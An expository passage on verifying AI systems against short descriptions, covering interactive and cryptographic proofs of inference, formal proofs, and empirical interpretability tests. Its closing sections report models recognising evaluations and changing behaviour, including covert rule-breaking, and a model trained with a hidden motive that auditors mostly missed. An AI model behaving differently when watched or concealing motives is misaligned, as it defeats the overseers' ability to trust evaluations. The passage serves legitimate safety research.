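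Suppose the program really refuses 9,949 passing sheets and the developer still claims one mismatch. The true g₁(0) and g₁(1) add up to 9,949, so he has to send a different polynomial whose values add up to 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 can agree at no more than 10 points, because their difference has at most 10 roots. The chance that r₁ is one of those points is about 10/2^61. If it is not, he starts the second round with another false claim and faces the same odds. The final check exposes any false claim that remains, so he succeeds only if he is lucky in at least one of the 20 rounds. The probability of that is at most about

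20 × 10 / 2^61 = 200/2^61,

or one in 10^16. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) and *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) give the general bound, which is the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. It holds however much computing power the developer has.

The checker must draw her random numbers from the whole field. If she picked only 0 or 1 each time, she would test a single random sheet, and a developer who lied about one sheet would nearly always go undetected. She must also choose each number after the developer has sent that round's polynomial, or he could pick a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that number. And she must reject any polynomial whose degree is too high, because it could agree with the true one at more points. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked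 Core* (2026) includes this degree check in its formal treatment.

Once the verifier has accepted the count, the developer can tell her which sheet is the exception. She runs both programs on it and confirms that they differ. The rule must then be right on the other 1,048,575 sheets, so the 420-bit description, which includes the exception, is a full match.

### Who does the work

The developer sends 220 numbers, which total less than 2 kilobytes. The verifier evaluates g once and does a few hundred other additions and multiplications. Using the obvious method, the developer evaluates g about 11.5 million times, or 11 times per sheet. With 40 questions, the verifier's part doubles to 40 rounds, but the developer's would take about 140 days at a million evaluations a second.

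With 200 questions, the developer would need about 10^61 evaluations, too many for any real developer. The proof would also need a field with more than 2^200 elements, because in a smaller one the number of mismatches could be a multiple of the modulus, which would make the sum zero. Interaction spares the verifier the exhaustive search, but somebody still has to do it unless the programs have a structure that allows a shortcut.

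Another problem is that deep networks can make the messages very long. When two parts of a formula contain the same answer, multiplying them adds the powers of that answer together, which can double the power at each layer. After 30 layers, the power could reach 2^30, and each message would need about a billion coefficients.

The *GKR protocol*, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, avoids this by giving every layer its own polynomial, so the degrees stay low however many layers there are. If a layer has 1,024 values, we can number them with 10 bits and treat the layer as a function of those bits. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that the function's *multilinear extension* is a polynomial that gives the same values on zeros and ones, with no variable raised to a power above 1. The developer begins with a claim about the output layer. A sum-check turns this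 into a claim about the layer before it at a random point, and this repeats until the claim is about the input and the verifier can check it.

Used this way, the protocol proves that a network gave a particular output on one input. Good implementations need work roughly proportional to the size of the calculation. To count mismatches over every answer sheet, the developer would have to include running both programs on each sheet, so his work would again grow with the number of sheets.

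### Interactive proofs for machine learning

Sampling can show that a description is wrong on about 4 percent of inputs, but it is harder to show that no other description of the same kind would be much better. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised the task of verifying this second claim. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, an honest prover should be able to convince the verifier to output a hypothesis nearly as accurate as the best one in a fixed class, such as all rules that give points for each yes answer. Ideally, the verifier uses far fewer examples than the prover.

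Chaitin's theorem does not prevent a proof of this claim, because the claim is about how error rates compare within one class, not about the shortest possible program. It resembles a completeness claim in that both mean nothing much better exists.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a verifier can confirm an error rate with less work if the developer helps. Suppose the developer says a description is wrong on 12 percent of inputs, and the verifier wants to be able to tell this from 13 percent. Alone, she would need to evaluate on the order of 10,000 random inputs. With his help, she draws the inputs and he reports which ones the description gets wrong. She checks that the total fits his claim, then evaluates about 300 of the inputs herself, chosen at random. To hide one percentage point, he would have to lie about 1 percent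 of the inputs, and 300 random checks would reveal a lie with about 95 percent probability.

When the two rates differ by g, the checker needs about 1/g² evaluations without a prover and about 1/g with one, ignoring constants. Even with a prover, she has to draw about 1/g² fresh inputs herself, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this when the rates are well away from 0 and 1. But if the data is artificial and comes from a shared generator, she only has to generate the inputs she checks.

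The saving matters most if each evaluation takes an expert's time, and less if a computer only has to compare two yes/no answers, which takes very little compute. A prover also adds little for descriptions that are nearly always right, because a test of 3,000 inputs that finds no mismatch already supports an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the mismatch rate.

Experts may also disagree. If the developer's labels and the verifier's differ on 2 percent of inputs, a gap of 10 percentage points effectively shrinks to 6. Once the disagreement reaches half the original gap, the protocol no longer gives a guarantee.

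A developer could instead train the system itself to be the prover, which would put into practice Hasan's call for proofs attached to outputs. Amit and colleagues proposed *self-proving models*, which prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so none can be larger than 6.

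A badly trained model will fail to convince the verifier more often, but it cannot make the verifier accept a wrong answer. This guarantee depends on how people designed the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts such hand-crafted verifiers with learned ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly, but human reviewers make mistakes. Self-proving models also need a task for which someone can write such a verifier, and a proof of one answer gives no information about the next.

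### Cryptographic proofs of inference

In the sum-check example, the verifier had the screening program's code. A company that sells access to a chatbot may want to keep the model's weights secret, and its customers may not have a computer that can run the model. The company can instead publish a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights, and attach a cryptographic proof to each reply.

A common form of commitment is a *hash*, which condenses a file of any size into a fixed number of bits, such as 256. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hash can therefore identify a model with billions of weights. But nobody can compute the model's outputs from the hash alone, so it is not a description of the model, and its length does not indicate how simply one could describe the model.

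*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives a protocol for proving that a committed transformer produced a given sequence of tokens from a given prompt. If the model samples tokens at random, the proof also covers the sampling, which uses a seed that the server did not pick. The proof works backwards through the layers using sum-checks, with lookup tables for steps such as rounding. A hash of the messages so far replaces the verifier's random choices, so the proof requires no interaction with the verifier. The protocol's error probability is about 2^(−103), under standard assumptions about the hash.

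Solberg uses numbers modulo a prime close to 2^31 because they are fast to process. Adding 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can already give a result near 2^29, so larger sums could exceed the prime and wrap around. A dishonest server could then present a different calculation that looks the same modulo the prime. To prevent this, Solberg proves limits on the size of every intermediate result.

Proof times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, proves about 110 tokens a second for the same model, according to Help Net Security's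 *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion of 400 billion weights active per token |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens a second |
| Cost relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 times on average, 94 at the heaviest load |
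| Size of one proof | 135 megabytes | 19 megabytes |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

(The two projects measured the cost of running the model differently, so that row is only a rough comparison.)

Spot checks are much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. The older system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the entire calculation for a 7-billion-weight model. But checking one path can miss an error elsewhere.

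### The proved model and the served model

Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a sum can change slightly with the order in which a processor adds the numbers. If that difference changes one token, it affects everything that follows. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step has one correct result.

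The integer version only approximates the original. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed on the most likely token at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every position. A company that wants to prove its replies exactly must therefore serve the integer model.

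*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by committing to the floating-point calculation as it ran and checking random parts of it to within a rounding tolerance. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. The main test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and the proof took 450 seconds.

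### From proving an output to proving a property

All these systems certify that particular weights produced a particular output, but not that any description of the weights is right. If the screening company proves to an applicant that its committed program refused her, she learns that nobody swapped the program or altered the result, but not whether the program follows the twelve-yes rule or whether the refusal was a bug.

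Proofs of inference can still make sampling more useful. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a company is running the model that outsiders evaluated. The company first commits to its weights, and the auditor then chooses 3,000 random inputs. The company can prove every output without giving her the model. If all the outputs match the description, she has her usual limit of 0.1 percent on the mismatch rate, though this would apply to the integer model. Later proofs can show that customers get the same model. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, the 3,000 proofs would cost about $190. Checking them would take one processor core around 16 hours.

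A developer can also prove the result of a calculation on the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to a model and its training data. Auditors can then request the value of any function of the model and data. Another system, Confidential-PROFITT, lets a provider prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the data.

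A developer could combine cryptographic proofs with the compact proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote for small transformers, which calculate a lower bound on accuracy from the weights. The developer could prove cryptographically that this calculation gives 95 percent for the committed weights. The verifier would then know that the secret network matches its description on at least 95 percent of all inputs. The calculation takes far less computation than running a large language model. But the cryptography cannot improve the bound, and nobody has a compact proof that gives a useful bound for deep networks.

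### What AI-written formal proofs change

Formal proofs also let a weak checker use the work of a stronger prover. In a language such as Lean, the prover writes out every step, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one against the axioms, regardless of how the prover found it.

Finding proofs that a computer can check has become much faster. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days. People had expected the task to take years. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that agents at the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a mathematics reference work of roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked code. Both projects started from mathematics that people had already written. The proof of the Riemann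 hypothesis in November 2026 was new, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts it at about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to check. Lean's developers confirmed the proof the next day by running their checker. Proof-checking kernels have had bugs, but several exist in different programming languages, and they are unlikely to all have the same bug.

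Agents like these could look for proofs that a description matches a system. For example, an agent could notice that the 200-question screening program just counts the yes answers, and build a short proof on that fact. The verifier would only have to run the kernel to check the proof. Agents could also try a much larger number of compact proofs about neural networks than a few researchers can write.

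But the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody has to check that the statement is the right one. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line goal, and a separate program compared it with the version in Lean's standard library. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked each other's, which exposed several false ones early.

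OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists confirmed, two weeks after the announcement, that the Lean code stated the right problem. The physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

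A formal claim about an AI system has to specify the weights, the rounding, the description and the permitted inputs. This is straightforward for the twelve-yes rule. But to prove that a chatbot gives only generic advice in an emergency, someone would first have to define "generic advice" in logic, and an AI that proves theorems quickly cannot settle what the rule's writers meant. The software that runs can also differ from the software in the theorem. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, but Help Net Security notes that the company does not promise that its paper, Lean version and running code all agree.

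Some true claims may also have no proof short enough to write down. The theorems that AI has proved so far have proofs of manageable length, but a network that matches its description only because many small errors cancel may not have one. If NP and coNP differ, some pairs of circuits that match have no short proof that they do, in any proof language. And when a residue is much longer than the Chaitin threshold for Lean's axioms, an agent cannot prove from those axioms that the residue has no further pattern, however long the proof.

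## How well do short descriptions of today's large models predict what they do?

Nobody has proved a useful bound on how often a deployed language model departs from a short description, so researchers test descriptions on examples. The descriptions are usually narrow claims, such as that a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request or that one part of the network responds to a certain topic, and they rarely predict the chatbot's exact words. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether the claim holds.

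### Published specifications

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models against specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their minimum standard was that a developer's model should follow that developer's specification, as judged by the model itself. Anthropic's model did so on 81.6 percent of prompts, OpenAI's on 75.9 percent and Google's on 64 percent. Google's specification was a 2022 list of rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, so its score is harder to compare with the others. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

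The failures do not show how often these models break the rules in ordinary use, because difficult prompts are overrepresented. For each statement in a specification, the researchers chose 20 prompts that had drawn replies ranging from very good to very bad. The test measures record match on these 2,360 selected prompts. A claim of approximate match would need many more prompts, drawn at random from real conversations. A model that passed 20 random prompts for a rule could still be breaking it about 14 percent of the time.

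Compliance with some rules is easy to judge. Under OpenAI's document, refusals should be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT-4.1 mostly complied, while models from other developers often wrote long refusals. The rule on imminent harm is much less clear, because its text doesn't specify whether preventing the harm matters more than giving only generic advice.

Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three developers gave similar overall scores. But judges can agree on a wrong verdict, as they did when they marked down several models for explaining CPR.

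### Explanations of single features

Other descriptions concern the *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token. Researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits these numbers into thousands of components called *features*. A language model writes a short explanation of a feature, such as "names of rivers", based on passages where the feature is active. A grader model then uses the explanation to predict how active the feature is on each token of new text. The correlation between predicted and real activity is the *simulation score*. In a simpler test called *fuzzing*, the grader receives a passage with some tokens marked and classifies whether they fit the explanation.

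These scores depend heavily on details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the random choice of passages accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores on one small model, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7 percent. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten best-explained features did not reliably overlap from one draw of passages to another.

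*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that some tests of explanations can be passed without using the explanation. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests in which most passages with an active feature are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activity on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored higher than the language models that had read the explanations.

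| Test | Score with the explanation | Comparison | Score of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fuzzing tests, 500 features of GPT-2 | 0.838 | "Yes" if the middle token is marked | 0.979 |
| OpenAI's simulation benchmark, GPT-4 as grader | 0.160 | Predict activity only in the first five passages | 0.227 |
| Ordinary text, the commercial model Jev as grader | 0.331 | Same grader, shuffled explanations | 0.013 |
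| Ordinary text, an open model with 8 billion weights as grader | 0.194 | Same grader, shuffled explanations | 0.019 |

(The first row shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The other rows show correlations, where guessing scores about 0.)

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code. A rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, still scored 0.969. The graders may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely followed the position of the marks in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a high score on a test that such shortcuts can pass is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

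The ordinary-text results are better evidence, because the score collapses when the explanations are shuffled. They also show that the explanations leave out a lot, since a correlation of 0.331 means that the predictions account for about 11 percent of the variation in a feature's activity. Even perfect explanations of every feature would not be enough to predict the model's outputs, because someone would still have to work out how the features combine to produce a reply.

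### Translating activity into text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes the whole activation at one token and one layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt version is ĥ and the average activation is h̄, the score is

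1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many tokens. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before the main training, when the first copy has only learned to summarise the preceding text, the score is 0.3 to 0.4. It ends at 0.6 to 0.8. The remaining 20 to 40 percent of the variance is a residue, and the score gives no indication of whether that residue has a pattern.

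Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If the first copy wrote "mouse" whenever the activation was about rabbits, and the second copy learned the same code, the score would not drop.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counts against such a code, at least in that case. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, and the NLA's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit words in the text with mouse words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

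However, many details in these texts are invented. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A reader model that saw only the NLA's text correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of questions about the original passage. It also predicted fairly well whether the open model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. But the original passage contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in the texts. In one example from a similar NLA, the passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's text gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

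Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, since a model can plan a word that is not yet in the passage. This explanation fits the invented names less well. When Lek and colleagues retrained three NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The training rewards any wording that helps the second copy rebuild the activation, including false wording. A different training method limited the increase but did not remove it.

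Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate when used briefly at the end of training, but using it throughout made the texts vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false. They also found that longer training could make the texts less useful. For example, the texts became worse at mentioning the method a model had used to solve a mathematics problem, even while the reconstruction score kept rising.

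### Predicting answers to changed questions

A description that matches a system should help someone predict what the system will do when the input changes. Researchers can test this by showing a predictor one of the model's answers, changing the question, and comparing the prediction with the model's new answer. They run the test with and without the description.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that 18 models gave for their own answers. The questions asked, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Each changed question differed from the original in at most two facts, and five other language models predicted the new answers. If A is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and B their accuracy with it, the measure of success is

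(B − A) / (1 − A),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the explanation has delivered a third of the possible 30 points.

The models' explanations of their own answers raised predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. But for the best models about two thirds of the wrong predictions remained, and 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

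These results support the claim that short descriptions approximately match what models do when yes/no questions are changed slightly, but they may not carry over to longer answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

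In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour in more natural conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The short description "the parameter names mislead it" therefore correctly predicts the effect of renaming them.

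They then tested whether access to a model's activations helps a predictor foresee such effects. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It did no better when it could also use an NLA, explanations of sparse autoencoder features, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's text stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

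Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they tried to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. None of their improvements to the NLA helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

Training a model to predict how edits affect its own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts, including ones with planted hints. However, tests that use only planted hints can be misleading. The researchers cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on such tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

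### Errors by the grader

Most of these scores depend on a language model's judgement, and changing the grader can change the result. On Neuronpedia's stored tests of the same 500 features, the score was 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. A grader trained on flawed tests may score well with little help from the explanation. Chen trained a small grader on Neuronpedia's passages, and a version that never received an explanation reached 83 percent of the score of the one that did.

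Grader errors are especially misleading when violations are rare. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 10 of 10,000 replies. The grader catches 8 of the violations but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other replies, which is about 200. The measured violation rate is then 2.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and only 8 of the 208 flagged replies are real violations. A lenient grader can instead make the rate look too low. If it never flags a good reply but misses half of the violations, the measured rate is half the true rate.

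A larger sample doesn't correct either error. The verifier needs to estimate how often the judge is wrong, for example by having people check some of its verdicts. They need to check replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged, or they won't find the violations it missed. If the judge is a copy of the tested model, it may also misread a rule the same way the model did and approve the resulting mistakes.

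### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, NLA texts suggested that Claude was treating its input as a test, although Claude never mentioned this in its own words. The figure was 26 percent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 percent for real conversations. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the figure exceeded 5 percent in 10 of 16 evaluations.

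Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check whether these figures are accurate, because nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rare on ordinary text, though they may be more common on text that resembles a test. Making the test prompts more realistic also lowered the figures, as one would expect if they measure recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simpler method, a linear formula applied to the activations, also distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models it examined.

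Recognising a test changes what a model does in some cases but not others, probably depending on the model and the situation. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing signs of recognition from the models' written reasoning made covert rule-breaking more common, and adding them made it less common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because its actions there have no consequences.

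How wrong a score is depends on which tests the model recognises as tests, as well as how many. Suppose a model would break a rule in 1 percent of tests if it recognised none of them, but never breaks it in a test it recognises. If it recognises a random 26 percent of tests, the measured rate falls only to 0.74 percent. If it instead recognises exactly the tests in which it would have broken the rule, the measured rate falls to zero, even though it recognises only 1 percent of tests. Elaborate safety scenarios may be both the most likely to provoke bad behaviour and the easiest to recognise. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

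### Are partial descriptions good enough?

Many interpretability researchers no longer aim to describe a model completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say their team at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods it can judge by how well they solve particular problems.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may become less effective for catching bad behaviour. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitors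 that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights, and that earlier evidence to the contrary came mostly from fixable problems. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites a related finding by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92 percent of certain neuron activations increased a model's average prediction error by only 2.9 percent. This is encouraging for describing typical behaviour, but an average can stay nearly the same even if the removed activity was essential to a rare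 behaviour. The same post stresses that interpretability was meant to help with unexpected situations.

The best argument for partial descriptions is that they can lead researchers to evidence that is easier to check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had been left in the original language. Anyone could confirm the fault by reading the examples, even if the NLA texts were wrong about other things. For this reason, Anthropic reads the texts for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

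A text that mentions nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. Anthropic gave automated auditors a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools. Even with the NLA, auditors missed the motive in at least 85 percent of attempts.
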